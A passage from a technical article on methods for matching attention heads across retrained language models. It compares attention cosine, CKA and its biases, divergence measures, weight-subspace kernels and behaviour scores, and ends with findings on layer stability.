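One attention head was known as a line width head because it helps the model track how many characters have passed since the last line break. Luger and colleagues found that, on broad text, it also attends between the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and between the parts of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". The instruction in the length series forbids line breaks, so two heads that both attend between the parts of words could match perfectly there even if only one of them does anything at line breaks.

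The other head had seemed to pick the answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts on which it was most active were multiple-choice questions. It seems to help the model repeat earlier text by identifying what is about to come up again, and choosing an answer is one instance of this. Multiple-choice prompts would show some of the head's real behaviour, but a match based on them might not hold for the rest.

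Narrow prompts are still useful for behaviour that broad text obscures. Luger and colleagues suspected that a third head picks out places that don't belong with the others. They wrote 185 sentences that each place five cities in one country, although one of the cities is abroad. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country's name to the foreign city than to any other city. In ordinary text the pattern was much less clear, and some of the head's examples had nothing to do with places.

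Repeated random tokens have a similar limit. They reveal heads that copy literally, but Luger and colleagues also found looser forms of induction, mainly in the middle layers. In a poem, for example, one head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because the words rhyme. Prompts made only of random tokens would miss such heads, because random tokens don't rhyme or form lists. It seems best to compute the main score on broad text and a separate score on each of a few targeted prompt sets.

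### Averaging over prompts

The method gives every prompt the same weight. The alternative, pooling, joins the flattened matrices from all prompts into one long vector per head and takes a single cosine. This weights each prompt by the product of the two matrices' norms. For sharp heads this product equals the number of tokens, so an 80-token prompt counts 5.3 times as much as a 15-token one. For even heads it is the harmonic number of the token count, so the longer prompt counts only 1.5 times as much.

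Equal weights give short prompts more influence than pooling does, and chance similarity is higher on short prompts. For two sharp heads with unrelated targets, the expected score is 0.22 on the short prompt and 0.06 on the long one. With one prompt of each length, equal weights give an average of 0.14, while pooling gives 0.09. Equal weights are reasonable because they keep one long text from dominating the result, but the difference between the two methods disappears if all prompts have the same length.

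Averaging the scores over all prompts can hide that a pair of heads matches on only some of them. A pair that scores 0.95 on half the prompts and 0.45 on the other half averages 0.70, the same as a pair that scores 0.70 throughout. The first pair may do the same job on prose and different jobs on code. A histogram of the scores, or an average for each kind of text, would show this.

The average can also select the wrong partner when the behaviour of interest is rare. Suppose that 5 of 100 prompts contain repetition and that the anchor is an induction head:

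| | 5 prompts with repetition | 95 other prompts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| True counterpart | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.904 |
| Head that mostly attends to the sink | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.909 |

The search picks the second head because it matches slightly better on the texts where the anchor head does nothing of interest. Adding more prompts of the same kind would not help, because the proportion of such texts would stay the same.

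### Checking the matches

Bali and colleagues report stability scores but not how much the matches depend on the choice of prompts. Most of the checks below use only the table of similarities for each prompt, which the method already computes, so they need no further runs of the models.

The simplest check on the choice of prompts is to split them at random into two halves, run the search on each and count how many anchor heads get the same best match both times. With 8 candidates, random choices would agree 12.5% of the time. All versions of one text in the length series must go into the same half, because the longer ones contain the shorter ones. Oskin made a comparable check when looking for heads that copy from distant text. Of the 16 heads chosen on one half of the novels, 13 were also among the 16 chosen on the other half. Two random choices of 16 heads out of 1,024 would have less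 than one in common on average.

High agreement between the halves shows that the result is repeatable, but not that it is correct. If a very diffuse head is the best match for every sharp head without a counterpart, it will be the best match on both halves. It helps to compare the agreement with a reference value, as Maiorca and colleagues do in a related test. They computed how a model's total attention is distributed over its depth, and found a correlation of 0.99 between two halves of the documents but only 0.37 between models of different architectures. The measure is therefore both repeatable and specific to a model.

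For more detail, one can resample the prompts by drawing 100 from the original 100 with replacement, so that some occur more than once and others not at all. Repeating the search on perhaps 1,000 such samples gives a range for each score and a count of how often each candidate wins. A match is secure, as far as these prompts go, if the same candidate wins 990 times, but not if it wins only 400. The range does not show how the scores would change on kinds of text that are missing from the set.

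The margin is the difference between the average similarities of the best and second-best candidates. It should be computed prompt by prompt, since both candidates tend to score low on the same difficult texts. If the difference averages 0.02 and has a standard deviation of 0.10 across prompts, its standard error is 0.010 with the 100 prompts of the main set and 0.022 with the 20 of the length series. The margin is then two standard errors in the main set but less than one in the length series. A small margin can mean that neither candidate is a real counterpart, or that the comparison model has two nearly identical heads that are both good matches. Comparing the two candidates with each other helps to distinguish these cases.

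To remove the effect of length, one can cut all prompts to the same number of model tokens, say 20, and then repeat the search at 60. A match that changes between the two lengths deserves a closer look. Zhao and colleagues ran a similar check while a model wrote up to 500 tokens, and report that matches mostly stayed the same. However, this is an easier test than a new set of prompts, because each step adds only one token to the same text.

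#### A second corpus

None of these checks can replace a second collection of texts. The clearest evidence comes from models that read images as well as text. Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, ranked the heads of Qwen3-VL-8B by their attention to the part of an image that a question is about, and took the top 100. They then changed one choice at a time and counted how many of the 100 heads remained:

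| What changed | Heads that remained, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| The images (comics or photographs) | 84 (median) |
| The type of question | 55 (median) |

The list looks almost perfectly reliable if we compare only the split halves, but asking in a different way replaces nearly half of the heads on it. Kadir and Sonntag selected heads within one model rather than matching them between models, so the numbers may differ for matching, but the two kinds of check could easily disagree in the same way.

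*Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (Ciernik et al., 2024) compared 64 image models on 23 datasets using CKA, a measure of similarity between whole sets of activations. Pairs of models with very high or very low average similarity scored about the same on every dataset, while pairs with middling similarity varied most. If attention similarities behave the same way, a second corpus matters most for heads with middling scores, such as those around 0.70 in the least stable layer.

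Cao, Yang and Zhao (2024), in *Head-wise Shareable Attention for Large Language Models*, suggest finding heads within one model that can share weights by measuring attention similarity on each dataset separately and keeping only the pairs that are highly similar on all of them. On a translation set and two sets of reasoning questions, they saw some consistency in which heads were alike. The equivalent rule for matching across models is to accept a partner only if it is the best match on every kind of prompt, such as web text, code and repeated random tokens.

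The rule will rightly reject some matches because the anchor head has no single counterpart. A retrained copy might divide the three jobs of the line width head among several heads, so that one is the best match on text full of dates and another on text with many line breaks. Each match would be right for its own corpus.

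## CKA and other ways to compare heads

So far, we have compared heads by taking the cosine of their attention matrices. Researchers can also apply other measures to these matrices, or compare the heads' weights, the vectors they write, or how well they do a known job. Bali and colleagues warn that CKA and similar measures can mislead. CKA does have serious faults, but some of them closely resemble those of the attention cosine, because CKA is itself a cosine.

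### Linear CKA

The vectors inside two models have different coordinates, so their entries cannot be compared directly. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) therefore proposes comparing the relations between vectors within each model. The method makes a table for each model of how similar every token's vector is to every other token's, then compares the two tables.

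Let $Y$ be the head output of one head, with one row per token, and $Z$ the head output of a head in another model on the same tokens. First subtract from every column its average, which is the "centred" part of the name. The entry of $YY^\top$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is then the dot product of the vectors that the head writes at tokens $i$ and $j$. Linear CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(Y,Z)=\frac{\langle YY^\top,\,ZZ^\top\rangle_F}{\lVert YY^\top\rVert_F\,\lVert ZZ^\top\rVert_F}=\frac{\lVert Z^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F\,\lVert Z^\top Z\rVert_F}$$

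The first form applies the attention cosine formula to a different pair of token-by-token matrices. It flattens them, takes their dot product and divides by their norms. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) describes the numerator this way, and the survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) calls CKA the cosine of the angle between the two centred matrices. The second form gives the same number and takes less computation when there are many tokens. With 4,500 tokens and the 768-entry vectors of GPT-2 small, it uses 768 × 768 matrices instead of 4,500 × 4,500 ones.

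Row $i$ of an attention matrix shows which tokens the head attends to for token $i$, while row $i$ of $YY^\top$ shows which other tokens receive a similar vector from the head, regardless of where the information came from.

CKA stays the same if we rotate one model's coordinates by $G$, because $Y$ becomes $YG$ and $YG\,G^\top Y^\top = YY^\top$. It also stays the same if we multiply all of a head's outputs by the same number, which cancels in the division, or add the same vector to the head's output at every token, which centring removes. $YY^\top$ has one row and one column per token, however long the vectors are, so CKA can compare two heads, two whole layers, or two models of different width.

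CKA should compare heads using their outputs after the output weights, rather than the mixture of values before them. Multiplying a head's value weights by any invertible matrix and its output weights by the inverse leaves the head's output unchanged. But it can stretch the mixture of values, which can change CKA even though a rotation would not.

An older family of measures, based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), also ignores stretching. Kornblith and colleagues proved that any measure of this kind gives the same result for all activations with at least as many independent directions as data points. On a 20-token prompt, CCA would give every pair of 64-dimensional heads the same score.

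They also trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different seeds and matched each layer to the most similar layer in another copy. Linear CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and five variants of CCA between 1.4% and 15.1%. On transformers the gap largely disappeared, and all the measures did reasonably well. The test relies on knowing that layer 4 of one copy should match layer 4 of another, and heads have no such known match.

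### Outlying tokens

A single token with a very large vector can dominate CKA. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, worked out how strong this effect is. Take two identical sets of activations for $n$ tokens and move one token's vector in one of them further and further away. CKA then approaches

$$\frac{1}{n-1}\cdot\frac{\lVert y\rVert^2}{\text{average of }\lVert y_i\rVert^2}\cdot\sqrt{D}$$

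where $y$ is the vector of that token before the move, and $D$ estimates the number of directions in which the activations vary. For 50 tokens, a vector of typical length and $D = 10$, the limit is 0.06, although 49 of the 50 vectors are the same in both sets. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), researchers could also change a model's activations so that the CKA between its layers took values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on what the model did.

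Outliers can also raise the score. If both models have a very large vector at the same token, that token dominates both tables in the same way, and CKA approaches 1 regardless of the other tokens. Davari and colleagues cite a finding that a few dominant data points explained why the later layers of large networks had looked almost identical. In language models, the first token is an obvious candidate for such an outlier because its hidden state is large, so a comparison of whole layers should at least be repeated without it.

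This sensitivity is partly useful for comparing head outputs. A head that attends to the sink on most tokens writes nearly the same vector at all of them, and centring removes that vector. The few tokens where the head does something else then determine its CKA with other heads. Those tokens hardly affect the attention cosine, which is why an induction head and an inactive head scored 0.94 on a text with three repeats. But CKA can overrate the match between two heads that are active at the same few tokens. If each head writes three unrelated vectors at those tokens, the two tables of similarities between tokens are almost identical and CKA is close to 1, even if the vectors differ between the heads.

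### Too few tokens

CKA between unrelated activations is not zero. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for random data. If both sets of activations vary equally in $P$ directions and there are $N$ tokens, it simplifies to

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{P}{P+N+1}$$

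The output of a head in GPT-2 small can vary in at most 64 directions, because it is a linear function of a value vector with 64 entries. Most of the variation may lie in far fewer directions.

| Tokens | Chance CKA, 64 directions | Chance CKA, 10 directions |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 4,500 | 0.01 | 0.002 |

On one 20-token prompt, two unrelated heads could thus have a CKA of 0.75. The simplest fix is to put the tokens of all prompts into one matrix before computing CKA, instead of computing it for each prompt and averaging. Pooling a hundred prompts of 45 tokens would correspond to the last row of the table.

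Murphy and colleagues show how misleading the bias can be. They compared image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same pictures, then shuffled the recordings so they no longer matched the pictures. CKA barely changed, while debiased CKA, a corrected version, fell to about zero.

The bias arises because the diagonal of each table compares every token with itself, which always gives a large positive number. Debiased CKA sets the diagonal to zero and adjusts the centring, and its values can range from −1 to 1. Recent work such as *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses it as the main measure. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that debiased CKA is too low on average when researchers record only a few of a network's neurons, even for perfectly aligned networks. This matters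 more for brains than for attention heads, because researchers can record all of a head's outputs.

Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that no estimator of CKA can be entirely free of bias. They study a related quantity that does have an unbiased estimator, the squared distance between the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKD}^2=\frac{\lVert YY^\top-ZZ^\top\rVert_F^2}{n^2}$$

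This is the simple version, with each table first divided by the number of neurons. The unbiased estimator leaves out the comparisons of a token or neuron with itself. The measure is a true distance, so if copies 1 and 2 are close, and copies 2 and 3 are close, then 1 and 3 cannot be far apart. CKA doesn't guarantee this, which is awkward when comparing 50 retrained copies. But the distance also depends on how large the outputs are, so two heads that write the same pattern at different strengths count as different. Xiong and colleagues don't recommend it over CKA in general.

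Another option is to compare only which tokens are close, not how close they are. For each token, one lists its $k$ nearest tokens in each model and counts how many appear in both lists. Gröger and colleagues show that with $n$ tokens, unrelated activations share a fraction $k/(n-1)$ of these neighbours on average, regardless of width. This measure and CKA can lead to different conclusions. When they compared vision and language models, CKA rose with the language model's ability, with a correlation of 0.86, but the correlation fell to 0.45 after a correction for chance. The correlation for shared neighbours stayed near 0.85 after correction.

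Part of the difference may lie in what CKA measures. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that stretching all distances unevenly can lower CKA even if their order, and therefore the lists of neighbours, stays the same. Gröger and colleagues also caution that their correction assumes interchangeable data points. Tokens from one text are not, so a shuffle should move whole texts rather than single tokens.

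### When attention and outputs disagree

Suppose a text has four tokens, "cat", "dogs", "table" and "chairs". The anchor head attends only to the current token and writes +1 for an animal and −1 for furniture, along a single direction. Candidate 1 also attends only to the current token, but it writes +1 for a singular noun and −1 for a plural noun. Candidate 2 writes the same values as the anchor head but attends to the first token in the same category (animal or furniture), so "dogs" attends to "cat" and "chairs" attends to "table".

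| | Tokens it reads from | Outputs | Attention cosine with anchor | CKA with anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchor head | cat, dogs, table, chairs | 1, 1, −1, −1 | | |
| Candidate 1 | cat, dogs, table, chairs | 1, −1, 1, −1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Candidate 2 | cat, cat, table, table | 1, 1, −1, −1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The attention cosine selects candidate 1 and CKA selects candidate 2. The anchor head's similarity table has +1 for two words of the same kind and −1 otherwise, while candidate 1's table has +1 for two words of the same number and −1 otherwise. These tables agree in 8 of their 16 entries, so their inner product is zero. Candidate 2 has the same table as the anchor head, although the two heads attend to the same token in only two of four rows.

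CKA ignores reversals of direction, so a third candidate that writes −1 for animals and +1 for furniture would also have a CKA of 1 with the anchor head. A name mover and a head that makes the same name less likely could therefore have a CKA of 1. One can check the direction directly within one model, but across two models the sign only has a meaning after one aligns the coordinates or looks at the effect on the predicted words.

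Both results are valid because the two measures describe different halves of a head. Computing the CKA of the heads' outputs would be a useful second check on pairs selected by attention, and it would take little compute. Bali and colleagues apply CKA to the residual stream, and the next section covers those results with their other findings.

### Pearson correlation

Pearson correlation is the cosine of two lists after subtracting from each its own average. It changes less here than one might expect. The lower triangle of an attention matrix for $n$ tokens has $n(n+1)/2$ entries, and they sum to $n$ because each row sums to 1. Every head therefore has the same average entry,

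$$\frac{n}{n(n+1)/2}=\frac{2}{n+1}$$

Subtracting the average lowers the inner product by the number of entries times the square of this average, and lowers both squared norms by the same amount:

$$r(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F-\frac{2n}{n+1}}{\sqrt{\left(\lVert A\rVert_F^2-\frac{2n}{n+1}\right)\left(\lVert B\rVert_F^2-\frac{2n}{n+1}\right)}}$$

The quantity $2n/(n+1)$ is always below 2, and on 50 tokens it is 1.96. Subtracting it hardly matters for a sharp head, which has a squared norm of 50. Two sharp heads that agree in 35 rows have a cosine of 0.70 and a correlation of 0.69. An even head has a squared norm of only 4.50, so the subtraction removes almost half of it. Two diffuse heads with squared norms of 6 and no more overlap than chance have a cosine of 0.75 and a correlation of 0.63.

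The correlation is still far from zero because an even head's weights are not equal across the triangle. They are large in the first rows, where few tokens are visible, and small in the last. To remove this pattern too, one can subtract from each row its own average, which is $1/i$ in row $i$. The quantity to subtract is then the harmonic number $H_n$ instead of $2n/(n+1)$:

$$r_{\text{row}}(A,B)=\frac{\langle A,B\rangle_F-H_n}{\sqrt{\left(\lVert A\rVert_F^2-H_n\right)\left(\lVert B\rVert_F^2-H_n\right)}}$$

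This version has a convenient property. Shuffling the visible weights within each row of one head gives an average inner product of exactly $H_n$, so the expected score after shuffling is zero for any two heads, however concentrated they are. The three candidates from the worked example of the matching procedure now come out as follows:

| | Cosine | Pearson | Row-centred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate A (mostly previous token) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
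| Candidate B (even) | 0.86 | 0.58 | undefined |
| Candidate C (current token) | 0.44 | −0.25 | −0.73 |

Candidate B has no score in the last column because it spreads its attention evenly, so centring its rows leaves only zeros. For nearly even heads, the row-centred score depends on tiny differences, so the comparison should exclude heads whose norm after centring is below a set minimum. Row-centring also doesn't remove the effect of attention sinks. Two heads that each put 80% of their attention on the same sink, but otherwise have nothing in common, still score 0.94 on 50 tokens.

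Including the masked entries above the diagonal changes the Pearson correlation but not the cosine. With them included, the average entry is $1/n$ and the quantity to subtract is 1, so the Pearson correlation is closer to the cosine than it is without them. Swapping heads and measuring perplexity, as a later section describes, can test whether cosine or Pearson finds better substitutes for a head.

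### Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation

Each row of an attention matrix is a probability distribution over the visible tokens, so measures for distributions apply too. For two rows $p$ and $q$ with average $m = (p+q)/2$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence is

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_j p_j\log_2\frac{p_j}{m_j}+\tfrac12\sum_j q_j\log_2\frac{q_j}{m_j}$$

It is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that have no token in common. (With natural logarithms the maximum is 0.69.) Total variation distance is simpler:

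$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\tfrac12\sum_j\lvert p_j-q_j\rvert$$

The total variation distance between two attention rows is the share of attention that must move to turn one into the other. For the rows (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), it is 0.1, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.015 bits. To compare two heads, one averages either measure over rows and prompts, which gives every row of a prompt equal weight.

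Total variation also limits how much a difference in attention can change a head's output, whereas a cosine of 0.95 implies no such simple limit. Replacing a head's attention row with one at total variation distance $t$, while keeping its value and output weights fixed, changes the vector it writes by at most $t$ times the largest distance between the vectors it could write from any two visible tokens.

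The measures can rank pairs of heads differently. Here are three pairs of rows with 50 visible tokens, where overlap is 1 minus the total variation:

| Pair of rows | Cosine | Overlap | Jensen–Shannon (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both give 0.8 to the first token and 0.2 to different tokens | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| One sharp, one even | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.93 |
| Both diffuse, independent scores ($\sigma = 0.6$) | about 0.70 | about 0.67 | about 0.12 |

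The first pair is the most similar by cosine and overlap, but the third is the most similar by Jensen–Shannon divergence, although its heads have nothing in common but their spread. The sink affects cosine the most because cosine multiplies weights together, so large weights count disproportionately. Overlap counts each unit of attention once. But the flip rates of Papamichalis and Ruane showed that switching to another of these measures doesn't solve the sink problem. Only the Aitchison distance, which they prefer, separates the sink from the rest.

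None of these measures accounts for token order. A head that attends one token back scores as no more similar to a head that attends two tokens back than to one that attends 40 tokens back.

### Similar heads in dissimilar layers

Wu and colleagues searched for each head's most similar head in another model, and also compared all the heads of a layer at once. For the layer comparison, they used sentences from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of annotated English text, to build a matrix of attention weights with one row for every pair of words in a sentence and one column for every head. They then computed CKA between two such matrices, which compares the layers' attention rather than their activations.

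Wu and colleagues found more similarity between models from different families when matching individual heads by Jensen–Shannon divergence than when comparing whole layers by CKA. They took this as evidence that models can share similar heads even when their layers differ, as one would expect if some kinds of head are common to all language models and others are not.

The comparison is weaker evidence than it seems because the two scores are computed differently. The first takes the best of 12 or 16 candidates, which raises it even for unrelated heads, and the second does not. The scores also have different scales, so a brighter cell in one chart doesn't by itself mean greater similarity. Models from different families also had different training data. GPT-2's layers, except for the lowest ones, all looked very similar to one another, but a shared attention sink on the first token could produce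 that similarity.

Their results for activations were the opposite. Single neurons in one model rarely had a close match in another, but whole layers were fairly similar under CKA. Each "neuron" here is one entry of a layer's output vector, so it depends on the model's arbitrary coordinates. Attention matrices don't depend on these coordinates, so single heads can match across models even though single neurons rarely do.

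Layers of GPT-2 small were most similar, by a CCA-based measure of attention, to layers at the same relative depth in GPT-2 medium, so layer 6 of 12 would correspond to about layer 12 of 24. When models differ in depth, the search could therefore use the same relative depth instead of the same layer.

### Weights and the Projection Kernel

Comparing heads by their weights requires no prompts, so the result can't depend on whether the text triggers a head's behaviour. In GPT-2 small, a head's query weights can pick up only a 64-dimensional subspace of the 768-dimensional residual stream, and its key, value and output weights each have a subspace as well. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira, January 2026) proposes the Projection Kernel, which measures how much two such subspaces overlap.

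Let the columns of $U$ and $U'$ be perpendicular vectors of length 1 that span the two subspaces. Then

$$\mathrm{PK}=\lVert U^\top U'\rVert_F^2=\sum_{i=1}^{64}\cos^2\theta_i$$

where the $\theta_i$ are the principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest angle among the directions perpendicular to that pair, and so on. The value is 64 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. If both subspaces consist of whole coordinate axes, it is simply the number of axes they share.

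For two random subspaces, the expected value is $64^2/768 = 5.3$, with a standard deviation of only 0.1. Pairs of real heads within one model often have values far from this. Yamagiwa and colleagues found the largest deviation when they compared query weights with query weights, so a value above 5.3 may reflect something most of the model's heads share.

The Projection Kernel does not depend on the size of the weights or the choice of basis within the head. Basis invariance suits attention because a change of basis can leave the attention matrix unchanged. The Composition Score, an older measure, divides the norm of the product of two weight matrices by the norms of both matrices, so a few dominant directions can determine the result.

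Yamagiwa and colleagues tested CKA and the Projection Kernel on GPT-2 small, where earlier work had labelled heads by function, such as name movers and induction heads. They ranked pairs of heads by how well the output of an earlier head fits the weights of a later one, and checked how many labelled heads ranked near the top. Since 36 of the 144 heads were labelled, a random ranking would score roughly 0.25 and a perfect one 1. The Projection Kernel scored 0.40 on average, CKA applied to the weights 0.36, and the Composition Score 0.27. But when they compared outputs with value weights, CKA scored 0.41 and the Projection Kernel 0.29.

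Another test is closer to matching heads, since it measured whether heads with the same job have similar weights of the same type. The Projection Kernel ranked a pair that shared a job above a pair that didn't about 81% of the time, compared with 79% for the Composition Score and 72% for CKA. But pairs that share a job are so rare that most of the top-ranked pairs were false matches.

The measure did lead to a new finding about head 4.7, which had unusually strong connections to many other heads. When Yamagiwa and colleagues looked at its attention, they found that it attended mostly to the current token. This shows that it is sensible to use the weights to choose which heads to examine and the attention matrices to see what those heads do.

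Because this comparison leaves out the input, it counts every direction in a subspace equally, including those the model's activations rarely use. It also treats queries and keys separately, so it doesn't capture how they interact. Two heads could have identical query and key subspaces even if one attends to words of the same kind and the other to words of a different kind. Yamagiwa and colleagues leave out the normalisation steps and the feed-forward layers, and have not tested models that encode position by rotating queries and keys, as many recent ones do.

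#### Aligning two models first

All of these comparisons were within GPT-2 small. Rotating both subspaces together does not change the Projection Kernel, but the coordinates of two retrained copies differ by a rotation. If a copy contained exactly the same head in randomly rotated coordinates, the kernel's expected value would be 5.3, the same as for unrelated heads.

One therefore has to align the copies first. A standard method is to run both on the same text, collect their residual streams $X_1$ and $X_2$ at the same layer, and find the rotation $G$ that makes $X_1G$ as close as possible to $X_2$. If the singular value decomposition of $X_1^\top X_2$ is $U\Sigma V^\top$, then $G = UV^\top$. One then multiplies the first copy's subspaces by $G^\top$ and computes the Projection Kernel as before. McCann's result on the Pythia models, where one fitted rotation made a sparse autoencoder work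 almost as well on another seed, suggests that this approach could work for retrained copies.

The alignment is computed from text, so the comparison is no longer independent of input. It still seems to require less of the text than matching attention does, since the text only has to be enough to work out how the coordinates correspond and doesn't have to trigger each head's behaviour. But directions that are rarely active on the text will be poorly aligned, and any alignment error lowers the overlap between true counterparts. Models of different width can't be aligned by a rotation and need a more general linear map.

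### Scores for known behaviours

A last approach starts from a job and measures how well each head does it, as the tests for induction heads on repeated random tokens do. If the text is $L$ random tokens followed by the same $L$ tokens again, the right target for token $i$ in the second half is at position $i-L+1$, and the score is the average attention to these targets:

$$\text{induction score}=\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=L+1}^{2L}A_{i,\,i-L+1}$$

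Scores for other jobs average a different entry from each row. The previous-token score averages $A_{i,i-1}$, the current-token score averages $A_{i,i}$, and the duplicate-token score averages $A_{i,i-L}$, the attention to the earlier occurrence of the same token. Each score is the inner product of the attention matrix with a fixed template, the matrix of an ideal head for that job, divided by the number of rows. These scores compare each head with the same ideal rather than with another head.

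Scores like the induction score can compare heads from models with different tokens, coordinates, widths or depths, because each model can run on its own random sequence. They are also easy to interpret, since a head with an induction score of 0.9 gives 90% of its attention to the right tokens on average.

A high score in both models also guarantees some agreement. If two heads each score 0.9 on the same sequence, their rows overlap by at least 0.8 on average, because each has at most 0.1 of its attention elsewhere. But two heads that each score 0.1 could be identical or have nothing in common, and most heads score low on any given job.

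A head with a high score may also have other functions. Yamagiwa and colleagues point out that head 10.7 in GPT-2 small, one of the heads that make a name less likely, also has a high induction score. These scores also don't measure what the head writes, so two induction heads could have the same score even if one makes the repeated token more likely and the other makes it less likely.

Turning a score into a label requires a cut-off, which is partly arbitrary. Yamagiwa and colleagues labelled a previously unlabelled head as an induction head or previous-token head if it was among the ten highest scorers for that job. Earlier work had listed heads 0.1, 0.10 and 3.0 as duplicate-token heads, but when Yamagiwa and colleagues repeated the measurement, they replaced 0.10 with 0.5, which had the highest score. If two studies can disagree about the same model, a difference between the lists for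 two models is weak evidence that the models differ, so it is safer to compare the scores themselves.

Behaviour scores are most useful for checking the other measures. If the attention cosine matches an anchor head with an induction score of 0.9 to a head that scores 0.1, while another candidate scores 0.9, the match is probably wrong. This check works only for the few behaviours that researchers have already described.

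### The measures side by side

| Measure | What it compares | What it ignores | Same tokens needed? | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | Attention matrices | The model's coordinates | Yes | What the head writes; shared sinks and diffuse heads raise the score |
| Pearson correlation | Attention matrices | Coordinates; the average weight | Yes | Same as cosine, but less affected by diffuse heads |
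| Jensen–Shannon, total variation | Rows of attention matrices | Coordinates | Yes | What the head writes; unrelated diffuse heads look alike |
| Linear CKA | Head outputs or whole layers | Rotation, reflection, uniform scaling, a constant shift | Yes, or the same words | Where the information came from; the sign of the output; outliers and short texts distort it |
| Centred kernel distance | Head outputs or whole layers | Rotation, reflection, a constant shift | Yes, or the same words | Cannot tell a weaker copy of a head from a different head |
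| Shared nearest neighbours | Head outputs or whole layers | Anything that keeps each token's neighbours | Yes, or the same words | How far apart the tokens are |
| Projection Kernel | Weights | Size of the weights; basis within the head; a rotation of both heads together | No, but separate models need aligning | How queries and keys fit together; which directions the model uses |
| Induction score and similar | Attention on specially made text | Coordinates, width, depth, tokeniser | No | Every other job, and what the head writes |

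## What the method found in retrained language models

Bali and colleagues trained 1,210 language models from scratch in 26 configurations and compared their heads using the attention cosine. Twenty-four of the configurations are small, with 2, 4 or 8 layers. They also differ in whether they have MLP layers (the parts of a transformer that process each token separately) and whether they were trained with Adam or AdamW. Both training rules adjust the weights to lower the model's prediction error, but AdamW also shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which is called weight decay. The other two configurations have the architecture of GPT-2 small, one trained with Adam and the other with AdamW.

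The researchers trained 50 copies of each small configuration on 2 billion tokens of C4, a collection of web text, and five copies of each GPT-2 configuration on 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, an open imitation of GPT-2's training data. The 12-layer GPT-2 models are also wider than the small models and use a different tokeniser, so differences between them and the 8-layer models could come from something other than depth. Comparisons among the 2-, 4- and 8-layer models are safer.

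### The dip in the middle layers

The stability of a layer is the average of its heads' stability scores. In the 8-layer model with 8 heads per layer, MLP layers and Adam, it is 1.0 in the first layer, falls to about 0.70 in the fifth and rises again towards the end. In the 8- and 12-layer models generally, the least stable layer lies between 0.4 and 0.8 of the way through the network, whichever optimizer they used. If every layer were equally likely to be the least stable, we would expect this in only about four of the ten configurations. The dip therefore seems to be a regular feature of the score, although the configurations are too similar to count as ten independent tests.

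Bali and colleagues also report that the gap between the most and least stable layers is wider in deeper models. Some widening would occur even if depth had no effect, because the gap between the highest and lowest values tends to grow with the number of values. If each layer's stability were drawn independently from the same normal distribution, the expected gap would be 1.1 standard deviations for 2 layers, 2.1 for 4, 2.8 for 8 and 3.3 for 12. Comparing models by the variance across their layers would avoid this problem.

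As mentioned earlier, the stable layers are also the ones whose heads resemble one another. Bali and colleagues measured this with a quantity they call commonness, which is a head's average cosine similarity to all the heads in its own layer. The average includes the head itself, which always scores 1. If $\bar c$ is its average similarity to the other heads in a layer of $H$ heads, then

$$\text{commonness}=\frac{1+(H-1)\,\bar c}{H}$$

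Including the head itself makes layers of 8 heads look slightly more uniform than layers of 16, but it doesn't affect comparisons between the layers of one model.

Bali and colleagues conclude that middle-layer heads are both the most distinctive and the hardest to reproduce. But any candidate matches well in a layer of similar heads, as these invented scores for two layers illustrate:

| | Layer of similar heads | Layer of distinct heads |
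|---|---|---|
| Best match in the other copy | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Random head from the same layer of the other copy | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.03 | 0.35 |
| Difference as a share of the largest possible | 0.60 | 0.54 |

The first layer is far more stable on the raw score, the second scores higher on the difference, and the two are about equal on the last measure. If the copies have a similar mix of heads, $\bar c$ should be close to the random-pair score, so comparing the published stability and commonness curves would give a first estimate of the difference. Part of that difference would still come from picking the best of 8 or 16 candidates.

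Some evidence suggests that early layers contain many interchangeable heads. In *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?*, Li, Tai and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 12 layers of 12 heads and looked for heads whose attention hardly changes from text to text. The quarter of heads that changed least were mostly in the earlier layers. They were more diffuse than the other heads there, with an average entropy of 0.84, against 0.68 for the others, on a scale where 1 is perfectly even. Diffuse heads match one another easily, but the texts were 4,096 tokens long, so the same heads might look different on prompts of 15 to 80 tokens.

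A score of 1.0 in layer 1 may also reflect real agreement. Layer 1 receives only the tokens and their positions, which are the same for every copy, while layer 5 receives the output of four earlier layers. Training could plausibly produce more varied results in layer 5. The norms of the attention matrices and the row-shuffling baseline would help distinguish these explanations.

### Where the matches are

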